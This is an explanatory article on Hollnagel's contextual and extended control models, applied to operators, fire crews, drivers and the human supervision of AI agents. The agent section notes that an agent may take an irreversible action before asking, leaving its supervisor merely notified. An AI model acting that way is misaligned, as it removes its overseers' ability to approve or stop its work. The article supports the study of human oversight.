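# Layered control-loop models of people and machines, applied to the oversight of AI agents

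## Control in systems made of people and machines

The contextual control model (COCOM) and the extended control model (ECOM) describe how people and machines together keep a process under control. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked for decades on industrial and aviation safety, developed both. They belong to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of research on nuclear power and other industrial plants in the 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers have used the models to study car drivers, airline crews, fire officers and teams balancing a gas network. Both models treat people and machines as a single unit, called a joint cognitive system, which the analyst defines by what it keeps under control.

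A recent kind of joint system pairs a person with an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The person sets a task and then has to keep some control over work that continues without them. Models of control help an observer identify which parts of the control the machine and the person each carry out, and where supervision fails when the machine's part runs faster.

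### Feedback and feedforward in a heated room

Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, used the thermostat as an example of a general pattern. The pattern has a process (the temperature of the room), a source of disturbances (a cold night, an open window), a controller that reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off, and a goal (keeping the room at 20 degrees). Hollnagel and Lind point out that without a goal, nobody could tell the controller from the process, and the two might as well count as a single system.

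Control here means the ability to direct and manage how events develop. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) turns this definition into a test for a driver and a car. Together they are in control if no unexpected conditions arise, or if they can avoid the unwanted outcomes of those that do. By this test, a warm room on a mild day is little evidence that a thermostat is in control, and an observer would learn more on a cold night.

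The thermostat works by a control loop, a repeating cycle of understanding the situation, acting on it and learning from the result. Its loop is simple. It reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off if needed, and reads again. It relies wholly on feedback, which means correcting an error after it appears, so the heating comes on only once the room has cooled. A resident who hears a frost forecast and turns the heating up in the afternoon is using feedforward, which means acting on a prediction before any error appears.

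Feedback needs no forecast, but it always comes late, and the longer the delay, the less useful it is. Hollnagel (2024), in an article for the aviation magazine *HindSight*, noted that human performance deteriorates when feedback is delayed, and drew large organisations as nested loops in which information takes hours or days to travel near the work and months or years to reach a regulatory body. Feedforward acts in time, but if the predicted frost never arrives, the house gets too hot. To predict anything, a controller needs a model of what it controls, and even a good model leaves things out. Hollnagel restates the law of requisite variety, an old principle of cybernetics, in everyday terms, saying that control is lost when something happens that the controller cannot recognise or cannot respond to. For example, a thermostat cannot recognise an open window, so the heating stays on until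 the resident closes the window.

### From the operator's mind to the joint system

In that house it makes little sense to ask whether the resident or the thermostat controls the temperature. Industrial control rooms raised the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Hollnagel and Lind describe power plants with several hundred valves, pumps and tanks, where automation handled most of the routine control. The operators supervised the automation and did whatever its designers had not managed to automate. Hollnagel and Lind cite an older description of the job as 99 percent boredom and 1 percent terror. In a rare disturbance that no designer had foreseen, an operator might have to take over functions with little preparation and diagnose the fault from thousands of separate alarms.

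Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, names three problems that led to the new field: systems were growing more complex, organisations were deploying computers badly (as in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant), and the models then in use were mostly linear and treated people as fairly simple information processors. Hollnagel and David Woods responded with a 1983 paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*. They rejected the idea that an analyst can break a man-machine system down by mechanistic principles, and proposed instead the concept of a cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and change its actions.

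On this account, the operator has a model of the machine, and the machine has an "image" of the operator, usually built in by its designers. Hollnagel and Lind observe that a guitar is designed for a right-handed player with five fingers on each hand, and a traffic light for someone who can tell the colours apart and follow a rule. Problems arise when the machine's image of the operator does not match the people who actually use it.

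Hollnagel and Woods later tied the definition more closely to control. In their 2005 version, a cognitive system can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends" (quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of their two books). This means keeping order where things would otherwise drift into disorder. A thermostat and a resident together qualify, but a simple thermostat alone does not, because it applies fixed rules and cannot change them.

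Baxter explains that a person alone is a cognitive system but never a joint one, and that two people, or a person using an artefact, form a joint cognitive system. The boundary of the system depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) treats an airliner's pilots, automation and technical systems as one joint cognitive system. The field concentrates on cases where using the artefact takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or the user does not set the pace of events. An AI agent working on a long task fits all three descriptions.

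People and machines that work together need to be studied as one system, not as an operator's mind plus a machine's design. One reason is the way failures are explained when the two are treated separately. *The Human in Control*, a paper by Hollnagel, notes that when a system performed differently from its specification, analysts traditionally attributed this to a failure of the technology or of the people. That may be adequate for a system that designers can specify completely, but in most workplaces people have to vary what they do to make up for what the specification left out. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the discipline of human factors has treated people as fallible machine parts and their variability as a defect, although few of its own remedies would work without that variability.

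Drawing one boundary around all the people and machines can hide who did what. Later writers have kept the joint system but distinguished the parts within it. Lundberg and Johansson, in their Joint Control Framework of 2021, describe episodes in which control may pass between people and technical systems, and they look for the handovers at what they call the joints. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents a person and an AI system as two cognitive agents working together, with the person in the leading role. Supervising AI agents seems to require both views. Whether the work stayed under control depends on the person and the agent together, but repairing a failure requires knowing which of them was running the loop that failed.

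### Neisser's perceptual cycle

Woltjer and colleagues trace COCOM's control loop to the perceptual cycle that the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. Neisser criticized the information-processing school, even though his 1967 textbook had earned him the title used in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*.

Neisser, in *Perceiving, Anticipating, and Imagining*, caricatured the prevailing theory of perception as a flow chart in which information enters at the left, is processed, stored and processed again, and comes out at the right as a conscious percept. He granted that some evidence supported the theory, because certain neural mechanisms respond selectively to features of the retinal image. But the chart did not explain why different people notice different things in the same scene, and it left out the act of looking for something.

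Neisser's alternative treats perception as a whole cycle that unfolds over time. Suppose he wants to see the clock on his office wall. He has a rough idea of where it is, and this expectation, which he calls a schema, directs his eyes. The information he picks up changes the schema, which then directs his next glance. If somebody has moved the clock, his first glance shows him that it is not where he expected, and he looks elsewhere.

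People cannot perceive without anticipating, yet they must not see only what they anticipate. The cycle meets both requirements because continued looking corrects the anticipation. Neisser adds that this contradiction would be fatal for a perceiver limited to isolated, unconfirmed glances. This bears on any supervisor who sees an automated process only now and then. His experiments with Robert Becklen showed that even continuous looking is selective. People who watched two superimposed videos and counted the basketball passes in one of them missed surprising events, such as a woman with an umbrella walking through the scene.

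Neisser placed this small cycle inside a larger one. A schema directs where the person looks, and at the same time a cognitive map of the building and its surroundings directs where they walk. This arrangement closely resembles Hollnagel's later simultaneous loops.

The main consequence of a cyclical model for the study of control is that it treats the operator as someone who seeks out information. *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012) adds that a cycle shows how each action builds on earlier ones and anticipates later ones, and that it gives the situation a direct influence on how people work. *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, 2001) reports that Hollnagel similarly objected to models that take an operator through a procedure step by step, because they fail to explain how flexible operators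 are and leave out the changing environment in which they act.

Woltjer and colleagues acknowledge that stage models of information processing, and the associated ideas of mental workload and situation awareness, are still widely used. Neisser makes a good case that a chart of stages is the wrong unit for describing an activity that goes on for minutes or hours and changes the situation it responds to, but he does not prove that the brain has no processing stages.

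### The two control models

COCOM, which Hollnagel published in 1993, rates how orderly a joint system's control is. Its four modes, from least to most orderly, are scrambled, opportunistic, tactical and strategic. The model relates the mode to factors such as how much time people believe they have, how many goals they are pursuing and what they know. ECOM, the extended control model, describes the levels at which control takes place. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau set out its four simultaneous loops in 2003 under the name Driver-in-Control, and Hollnagel and Woods presented ECOM in their 2005 book. The loops, from lowest to highest, are tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting, and the higher loops set targets for the lower ones. For example, a driver who steers perfectly but is heading for the wrong town has good control in the tracking loop and poor control at a higher level.

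### AI agents and the people who supervise them

The AI model inside an agent is usually a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send a message unaided. Other software, which developers call a harness, does that on its behalf. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the arrangement for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer:

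1. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment. The resulting text is the prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
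4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces its next output.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. This ends what Bolin calls a turn, and control returns to the user. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces a prompt that has grown too long with a shorter representation of it. Later actions in a long task may therefore be based on a condensed account of the earlier ones.

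Bolin writes as a software engineer and does not use Hollnagel's vocabulary, but the agent loop fits the definition of a control loop fairly well. When a command fails, the error message is feedback, and the agent can correct for it in the next command. Codex also has a tool for writing and updating a plan, which can serve as feedforward. Unlike a thermostat, the agent composes a new action each time and can change files that it will later read.

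The supervisor is the person accountable for the agent's work and can act on it in four ways. Instructing means stating a goal or a limit; in the loop that Bolin describes, the user's message opens a turn. Approving means permitting something before it happens, either a whole plan or a single tool call that the harness holds back until the supervisor agrees. Interrupting means breaking into a turn to redirect the work. Stopping ends the run but does not undo what the agent has already done.

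The errors a supervisor can catch depend on the level at which they oversee the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, warns that somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. The survey also observes that if an agent takes an irreversible action before asking, the supervisor is only being notified and no longer has control. The four acts also differ in timing. Approval makes the agent wait at a chosen point in its loop. Interrupting and stopping require the supervisor to complete their own loop of noticing, judging and acting before the agent finishes its next harmful step.

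Practice may not maintain a supervisor's ability to oversee an AI agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that greater autonomy makes users less able to oversee an agent, and that using such systems weakens the awareness, judgement and skill that oversight requires. It also calls for empirical research on this decline across different settings, so its argument is better read as a warning than as a measurement of how far the decline has gone.

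COCOM and ECOM describe observable performance, so an analyst can use them to describe a pilot, an autopilot and a coding agent in the same terms. Saying that an agent regulates its work means that its log shows steps that follow a plan and change in response to results. It doesn't imply that the neural network contains a planner, just as saying that a pilot regulates their work implies nothing about a region of the brain. An analyst can use such a description to locate the loop in which control was lost, but not to explain why the network produced one command rather than another.

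## Control modes in a simulated energy network

An observer using COCOM judges how much control a team has at a given moment from four parameters: how many goals its members are pursuing, how much time they believe they have, how thoroughly they evaluate the outcomes of their actions, and how they choose what to do next. The table follows the 2005 version by Hollnagel and Woods, which Lindbom and colleagues reproduce.

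| Control mode | Number of goals | Subjectively available time | Evaluation of outcomes | Choice of next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | From models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | From plans or experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | From habit or association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

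An operator in strategic control looks well ahead and weighs several goals against each other. In tactical control, the operator follows a known plan or procedure and looks only a little way ahead. In opportunistic control, the operator falls back on habit, and their next action depends largely on whatever is most noticeable, such as an alarm. In scrambled control, the operator has no control, and their next action bears no predictable relation to the situation, as when somebody panics in an unfamiliar emergency. Stanton and colleagues add that people sometimes use opportunistic control on purpose, trying things out to learn how an unusual problem behaves.

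Hollnagel thinks of control as continuous, so the modes are regions on a scale without sharp borders. Feigh's *Design of Support Systems for Dynamic Decision Making in Airline Operations* (2006) gives a longer list of characteristics, including the event horizon, or how far ahead people look. This horizon is extended in strategic control, narrow in opportunistic control and absent in scrambled control.

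The table should not be read as a ranking from good to bad. Hollnagel's 1993 book described strategic control as the ideal, but Lindbom and colleagues point out that the 2005 version does not recommend any mode over another, because the right level of control depends on the situation. For example, a fire officer who is still comparing evacuation routes when the fire reaches the building has chosen too high a mode.

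### Time and the change of mode

The control mode depends mainly on how much time people believe they have. Stanton and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a wrong action can take someone in scrambled control further from the goal, so they feel even shorter of time and panic more. A right action can bring them closer to the goal, so they feel less rushed and their control improves. Perceived time also depends on the time actually left, how fast the process is changing, the person's competence, support from their organisation and how easily they can get information from the interface.

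Hollnagel expresses the role of time as a simple relation. Let T<sub>E</sub> be the time needed to evaluate what is happening, T<sub>S</sub> the time needed to select an action, T<sub>P</sub> the time needed to perform it, and T<sub>A</sub> the time available. Control suffers when

T<sub>E</sub> + T<sub>S</sub> + T<sub>P</sub> > T<sub>A</sub>

The time allowed for resolving a problem can vary separately from the time the problem requires. Feigh makes the same distinction for airline schedules.

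Suppose an operator manages the gas supply of one area. Demand rises, and the pressure begins to fall from 22 bar by 1 bar a minute. It must not drop below 10 bar, so the operator has 12 minutes. Working out what has changed takes 5 minutes, agreeing on a response with the operators of the neighbouring areas takes 6, and carrying it out takes 3. That makes 14 minutes, 2 more than the operator has. If nobody notices the fall for the first 3 minutes, the shortfall grows to 5 minutes.

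The operator can save time by dropping a goal. One reason for consulting the neighbours was to limit the cost of changing the total gas flow. If the operator drops that goal and decides alone, selecting an action might take 2 minutes, which would reduce the total time to 10 minutes. The table shows the same pattern, with fewer goals in the lower modes. Moving to a lower mode can therefore be a sensible way to keep some control when time is short.

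A plan made in advance has a similar effect. If the operators agreed that morning which area would take less gas when another ran short, selecting the action might take only 1 minute, for a total of 9. The plan saves time only if they foresaw this kind of disturbance.

The operator can also slow the process down. Suppose it takes 1 minute to release gas from a storage tank, and this halves the rate at which the pressure falls, to 0.5 bar a minute. The pressure is then 21 bar and will take another 22 minutes to reach the limit, which is enough time for the full 14-minute response. The drawback is that somebody has to refill the tank later. *The Control of Unpredictable Systems* (Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund, 2002) includes slowing the rate of change among the ways to contain an accident once it has begun.

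This assumes that the operator knows how much time is left. An operator who wrongly believes there are 20 minutes will start the 14-minute response and run out of time. The same comparison between time needed and time available applies to a user trying to stop an email agent before its next deletion. In *Pace*, a research project at Linköping University, Söderholm is studying such limits for people who supervise autonomous vessels in search-and-rescue scenarios. The project aims to describe human and machine decisions together with their time constraints, so that software can manage them.

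### Twenty-four teams on a gas network

Stanton and colleagues consider their 2001 experiment the first independent test of COCOM. They wanted to know whether observers could reliably sort a team's behaviour into the four modes, and whether teams moved through the modes in order, without jumping from one end of the scale to the other.

Ninety-six people, 73 of them students, were recruited and formed 24 teams of four. Each team ran a simulated gas network in which each person managed one of four areas. Gas entered each area at a constant rate through a regulator, but consumers drew it off unevenly, and the participants learned of a change in demand only after it had happened. They had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar, preferably close to 10, while using the storage tanks as little as possible and ending the day with as much gas as they had started with. Changes to the overall flow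 carried heavy financial penalties. One area could draw more gas without a penalty only if another drew less, so the best solutions required the four people to coordinate.

The teams worked under four conditions, with six teams in each. In half of the teams, members worked together in one room. In the other half, they worked in separate places, linked by telephone and video. Within each half, six teams used a "virtual" display, a three-dimensional picture of the pipes, regulators and tanks, and six used an "abstract" display of two hexagons. A regular green hexagon represented ideal performance on six measures and a red one represented predicted performance, so any distortion in the red hexagon indicated a coming problem. Both displays had the same controls. Every team had an hour of training and then ran the network for about an hour without help.

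One of the researchers watched the recordings and assigned each minute to a mode. A second trained researcher independently coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes correlated at 0.793 (Spearman's rho). This is good evidence that the coders agreed on when control was higher or lower, but weaker evidence that they agreed on the modes themselves, because a rank correlation can be high even if one coder is consistently stricter than the other. Stanton and colleagues do not report how often the two chose the same mode.

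The table gives the number of times that teams moved down or up between each pair of modes.

| Pair of modes | Moves down | Moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic, skipping tactical | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled, skipping opportunistic | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled, skipping both | 0 | 0 |

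Only 5 of the 280 moves skipped a mode. If teams had been equally likely to move from each mode to any of the other three, about 115 moves would have skipped one. Three of the five were direct moves between tactical and scrambled control, which Hollnagel's model leaves some room for.

Teams fell into scrambled control 47 times and recovered from it 45 times, so their control did not decline steadily over the hour. But they left strategic control 19 times and entered it from another mode only 5 times. Many teams probably began the session with some long-range planning and never returned to it.

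The ordering result is strong, but it may be weaker evidence for the four modes than it seems. Anything that changes gradually will pass through neighbouring bands when an observer divides its range into four, even if the bands correspond to nothing real. The coder also knew the order of the modes while coding each tape minute by minute, and this knowledge could have led them to smooth out some jumps. The experiment best supports Hollnagel's idea of a continuous scale.

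Both groups of teams that shared a room spent more time in tactical control than the separated teams with the abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than the separated teams with the virtual display. The type of display made a significant difference only among the separated teams, where those with the abstract display spent more time in opportunistic control than those with the virtual display.

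The recordings suggest why. In some separated teams, nobody spoke for the first several minutes, and members tended to make decisions alone. The abstract display had less detail to search through, which should have left more time for planning, but the separated teams waited until the red hexagon was badly out of shape and then reacted. In the shared rooms, some people coordinated while others did the calculations, and team-mates quickly helped anyone who had misunderstood something. The best-performing team shared a room and used the abstract display.

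Stanton and colleagues did not vary or measure how much time participants believed they had, so the experiment does not test COCOM's central claim about time. They also do not report how performance varied with mode. They assume that tactical control is better than scrambled control, which is reasonable, but their data do not show how much better it is, or whether strategic control would have been better still.

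The teams were also new. Stanton and Ashleigh's earlier field study of working control rooms, which Stanton and colleagues summarise, found that teams less than two months old spent more time sharing information than teams that had worked together for over ten months. An experienced crew might therefore move between the modes differently. The software made predictions, but the participants decided on every change to the regulators and tanks. The experiment is therefore much more informative about people controlling a process together than about people supervising a machine that acts on its own.

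### Fire officers in a crisis exercise

In Stanton's study, a coder judged the mode as a whole. Lindbom and colleagues at Lund University tried to make that judgement more explicit by scoring the parameters separately. In 2010 they tested their protocol on 22 Swedish fire officers in training, in two groups of eleven. Each group acted as a command staff, remotely supporting an officer at the scene. The first exercise was the crash of an airliner with 85 passengers near a lake, and the second was an accident with a truck carrying hazardous goods.

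The evaluator divided the recordings into five-minute intervals and looked for four things in each:

- how much information the team sought
- whether it compared alternatives
- whether it followed a known procedure
- whether something like a ringing telephone interrupted its plans

Time pressure and predictions are hard to see on video, so the team also answered a questionnaire after the exercise. Each observation or answer counted towards one or more modes. The evaluator divided each mode's observation points by four and its questionnaire points by nine, added the results, and assigned the interval the mode with the highest total.

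Between minutes 25 and 30 of the airliner exercise, for example, one group looked only for information that the officer at the scene had just asked for, and sent extra units without discussing alternatives. Opportunistic control scored 0.92, twice as much as any other mode. In the next five minutes, the group stopped sharing information and nobody looked for more. Scrambled control now scored 0.56, tactical 0.45 and opportunistic 0.42, so the evaluator recorded a fall into scrambled control.

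That second result depends on one entry, the one for information seeking. Lindbom and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish a team that sought no information from one whose search the evaluator could not observe. If the evaluator had marked information seeking as unobserved in that interval, the score for scrambled control would have dropped to 0.31, and the interval would have counted as tactical. A protocol with explicit rules makes such a weakness easier to find than a single overall judgement does, but it does not remove it.

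In the airliner exercise, this group was mostly in opportunistic control, with three five-minute spells in scrambled control, while the second group was in tactical control throughout. In the truck exercise, both groups were mainly in tactical control. These ratings matched the instructors' opinion that the second group performed better and that both groups improved. However, the staff who played the people at the scene made the exercise harder for a group that was coping well, so the two groups did not face equal pressure. Lindbom and colleagues did not check whether a second evaluator would give the same ratings, and they did not compare the modes with measured outcomes.

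The number of goals was especially hard to rate. The fire officers rarely stated their goals aloud, and Lindbom and colleagues suggest that the questions about goals may need to be rewritten or removed. Woltjer and colleagues had similar trouble when they rated airline crews, and did not use the number of goals as a main indicator. So the first column of COCOM's table is probably the least useful for rating a real team, even though dropping goals is one of the main ways people cope with a lack of time.

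### Choosing a mode under a deadline

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came to COCOM by studying how airline operations managers work. These managers decide which flights to delay, cancel or give to another aircraft when weather or a breakdown disrupts the schedule, often with 40 to 50 flights leaving every hour. A manager may compare many solutions on a quiet day but run the whole fleet an hour late on a very bad one.

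In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues varied the time limit directly, which Stanton and colleagues had not done. Sixteen students rescheduled the flights of a small imaginary airline after a disruption, trying to strand as few passengers as possible. They had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes, and afterwards rated their own control mode on a scale from 1 (scrambled) to 10 (strategic). They reported significantly lower modes with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18, much as COCOM predicts. In a further run, a bomb threat suddenly forced an aircraft to divert, and 10 of the 16 students reported a change of mode.

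More time did not always lead to better solutions, though. Some of the poor results came from participants who reported tactical control when they had only 3 minutes. Feigh and colleagues think these participants may have tried a kind of planning that they had no time to finish. This explanation fits the view that a mode is good or bad only in relation to the situation, but it is no more than plausible, because the study had only 16 inexperienced students and relied on self-reported modes. The reported modes were also not significantly related to ratings of mental demand or effort, so a control mode seems to be more than another name for workload.

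In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett used these ideas to criticise the software then available to managers, whose designers mostly assumed strategic control. The software computes an "optimal" solution for the manager to approve, but the manager first has to describe the problem in enough detail, and then has to check that the solution works. A manager in opportunistic control has no time for either task, and one in tactical control may reject a solution that is too complicated to understand.

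Feigh and Pritchett proposed a tool with three settings. The strategic setting would help the manager compare many solutions and decide how to weigh stranded passengers, idle aircraft and cost. The tactical setting would support a standard procedure, check the result and warn the manager when the procedure no longer applied. The opportunistic setting would highlight the flight in the most trouble, let the manager delay or cancel it with a single click, and flag any solution that fell below minimum requirements. The tool has no setting for scrambled control because they regard opportunistic control as the lowest level such a tool can support.

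Ideally the tool would detect the manager's mode and switch by itself, but neither the pace of mouse clicks nor the other signs that Feigh and colleagues recorded in the student experiment were good enough for this. Feigh and Pritchett therefore left the switching to the users, and planned to test a prototype with working managers. However, a manager who misjudges the time left is likely to choose the wrong setting too. Feigh and colleagues suggest that the interface could help by displaying the features of the situation that should guide the choice.

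## Four layers of control in driving a car

A control mode is a single rating for a whole team at a given moment. With ECOM's four loops, an analyst can judge control separately at each level.

The model came out of a project at the car maker Saab, where engineers were adding functions that could brake or hold a speed on their own. Hollnagel and colleagues observed that drivers now had to cooperate, and sometimes compete, with several automated systems. Existing research treated driving either as a problem of guidance, with equations for how a car holds its course, or as a problem of human abilities. Other researchers had listed the tasks involved, in one case up to 1,700, but a list does not show how the tasks unfold over time. A driver may be keeping the car in its lane, overtaking a lorry, and watching the fuel and expected arrival time, all at once. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore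 wanted a model that treated the driver and the car as one system and allowed control on several levels at the same time.

### The four loops

Every layer runs a control loop of the same basic form. The table gives the characteristics that Hollnagel and colleagues assigned to each layer.

| Layer | Typical duration | How often it runs | Attention needed | Type of control | Automation in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
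| Targeting | Minutes | Seldom, mostly before the journey | High and concentrated | Feedforward | Low |
| Monitoring | 10 minutes to the whole journey | Regularly for the car, continuously for traffic and hazards | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | Feedback and feedforward | Low |
| Regulating | 1 second to 1 minute | Very often in town, less often in the country | High for uncommon manoeuvres | Feedback and feedforward | Medium |
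| Tracking | Under 1 second | Continuously | None | Feedback | High |

Tracking keeps the car at values the driver has already chosen, such as a speed, a distance to the car in front or a position in the lane. If a gust of wind pushes the car to the left, the driver turns the wheel slightly to the right. Skilled drivers do this with little effort and hardly notice it, but a learner may need to give it their full attention.

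Regulating supplies those values in order to get the car through a manoeuvre and into the right place relative to other traffic. A driver joining a motorway picks a gap between two lorries, a speed at which to reach it and a moment to move across, and tracking then holds the car to each of these in turn. Regulating is mostly feedback, since the driver keeps adjusting to what the lorries do, but it is partly anticipation, as when a driver slows down before a bend.

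Monitoring covers the state of the car and its surroundings, and produces the plans that regulating carries out. The driver checks the fuel, works out where the car is, reads road signs and watches for hazards. An occasional glance at the fuel gauge is enough, but traffic needs constant watching, so the table has two entries for monitoring in some columns. The gauge gives feedback about fuel already burned, while a sign warning of sharp bends allows feedforward.

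Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, such as arriving by nine or avoiding toll roads. It is almost entirely feedforward, because the driver commits to a goal long before any result is available. Drivers also judge their progress by roughly estimating the distance left. Hollnagel and colleagues count these checks as part of monitoring when the driver makes them regularly. At other times, something prompts the check, such as a landmark or a sudden uneasy feeling about where one is.

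### One late trip, down to the steering wheel and back

Suppose a driver has a meeting at 9:00. At 8:30 she is 20 km away, following a lorry at 60 km/h on a country road with a speed limit of 90 km/h. At that speed she will arrive at 8:50. Then a colleague calls to say the meeting will start at 8:45.

The new target passes down through the layers:

1. In targeting, she replaces "arrive by 9:00" with "arrive by 8:45".
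2. In monitoring, she works out that 20 km in 15 minutes means an average of 80 km/h. The lorry is too slow, so her new plan is to overtake it on the next straight.
3. In regulating, she moves closer to the lorry, looks for a gap in the oncoming traffic and settles on 90 km/h for the manoeuvre.
4. In tracking, her hands and right foot hold the car to the shorter distance and then, as she pulls out, to the new lane position and speed.

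By 8:33 she has found no straight stretch of road, has 17 km left, and needs to average 85 km/h. She pulls out into a gap she would have refused ten minutes earlier. The rear of the car slides on the wet road, and the electronic stability control brakes one wheel to straighten the car.

The slide now affects the higher layers of control. The driver could not hold her intended position through tracking, so at the regulating layer she abandons the manoeuvre and drops back behind the lorry, leaving more space. At the monitoring layer, she treats the slide as information about the road and plans to stay at 60 km/h, which means she will arrive at 8:50. At the targeting layer, she gives up on arriving at 8:45 and asks her colleague to start without her.

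Hollnagel and colleagues describe effects that pass both down and up the layers. A new arrival time can lead to riskier manoeuvres, and an active safety system that intervenes at the tracking level will affect regulating and, if the disturbance is large, monitoring as well. A small disturbance affects only the layer where it occurs. If the car had met only a gust of wind, the driver would have corrected the steering and forgotten about it.

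By their definition, a driver and car have effective control only if they have it on all four layers at the same time. A poor target leads to poor driving even if the layers below it do their work well. The driver in the example steered competently, but into a gap she accepted only because of her new deadline. Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish the act of driving, which is about safety, from the purpose of driving, which is about efficiency. A late driver tends to trade safety for efficiency.

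A problem in a lower layer can also disrupt the layers above it by using up the driver's attention. Tracking normally needs no attention, but on ice it may need all of it. The driver then stays on the road but stops reading signs or watching the fuel, and misses the exit. Woltjer and colleagues found something similar in airline crews, some of whom got stuck on short-term planning after a failure and considered where to land only late in the flight.

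The project used the model to define measures of lost control. For each layer, it listed what the driver and car have to achieve, identified how performance could deviate, and graded the deviations as mild, serious or severe. An evaluator can then judge a new function first on its intended layer and then check for effects on the others, whereas a single score for the whole drive would combine the intended effects with the side effects.

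### Michon's three levels

The best-known earlier scheme came from the Dutch psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into strategic tasks (planning the trip), tactical tasks (manoeuvring) and operational tasks (controlling the car). These correspond fairly well to ECOM's layers. Operational tasks are tracking, tactical tasks are mostly regulating, and strategic tasks cover targeting and the planning part of monitoring.

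Michon's terms "strategic" and "tactical" refer to kinds of task, while the same words in COCOM refer to degrees of control. For example, a lost driver who picks turnings at random is doing a strategic task in Michon's sense, but is in COCOM's scrambled control mode.

Hollnagel and colleagues objected to Michon's account of how control moves between levels, not to his having three of them. Michon thought a model should let control "switch from one level to the other" at the right moments, which to them implied that control sits on only one level at a time. They found the same limitation in Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, which was very influential in studies of industrial operators. A driver who starts planning a detour keeps steering, so a model in which control moves from steering to planning is incomplete.

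This is a good argument against strict switching, but Michon's sentence also allows a milder reading. A driver's attention moves between levels, and a driver thinking hard about a detour may well steer less precisely. ECOM is consistent with both facts, because all the loops keep running while the attention each one requires varies. The model is qualitative, so it does not predict how much steering suffers when planning gets difficult. Hollnagel and colleagues suggest adding mathematical models of particular functions, such as steering, where someone needs numbers.

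### What cruise control and lane keeping take over

Ordinary cruise control takes over one part of tracking, which is holding a speed. The driver still steers and chooses the speed, say 110 km/h, which is a regulating decision. Adaptive cruise control also keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, and it does a little regulating because it selects a lower speed when that vehicle slows down. With lane keeping, the car also controls its position in the lane, so it does most of the tracking on a clear motorway.

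PIARC, the World Road Association, classes adaptive cruise control with lane keeping as Level 2 automation, meaning the car handles at least two primary control functions. The level is useful for comparing cars but gives little information about the work left to the driver. In ECOM's terms, the driver still does all of the targeting, nearly all of the monitoring, and the regulating for any manoeuvre that involves more than following the car ahead.

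Problems can then arise between the layers even when every part works as designed. Suppose a driver has set the adaptive cruise control to 110 km/h and is following a lorry at 80, intending to leave at the next exit. The lorry moves out of the lane just before the slip road, and the car accelerates towards 110. The cruise control is tracking its target correctly, but that target belongs to a plan the driver has dropped. The cruise control has no representation of the exit, so the driver has to pass the change of plan down to it by braking or lowering the set speed.

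Automated lane keeping frees attention, at least for drivers who had to think about steering. An evaluation of the tracking layer alone would show only that the car stays closer to the middle of the lane. Safety also depends on whether the driver turns the freed attention to hazards or to a phone, and on how well they can resume steering at short notice.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

In 2003, Hollnagel and colleagues rated the automation of monitoring as low, but that has changed. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, and remote workers help when a car sends a request. Robotaxi companies do not describe this work in Hollnagel's terms, so the allocation in the last column is an interpretation.

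| Layer | Cruise control | Adaptive cruise control with lane keeping | Waymo robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Driver | Driver | Passenger chooses the destination, company sets the operating limits |
| Monitoring | Driver | Driver | Car, with answers from remote staff on request |
| Regulating | Driver | Driver, except for following the vehicle ahead | Car, with occasional suggestions from remote staff |
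| Tracking | Car holds the speed, driver does the rest | Car, within the system's limits | Car |

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information and advice, for instance about an unusual road closure. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, staff can suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. This is closer to targeting than advice about a road closure is, because the staff are ruling on exceptions to a limit.

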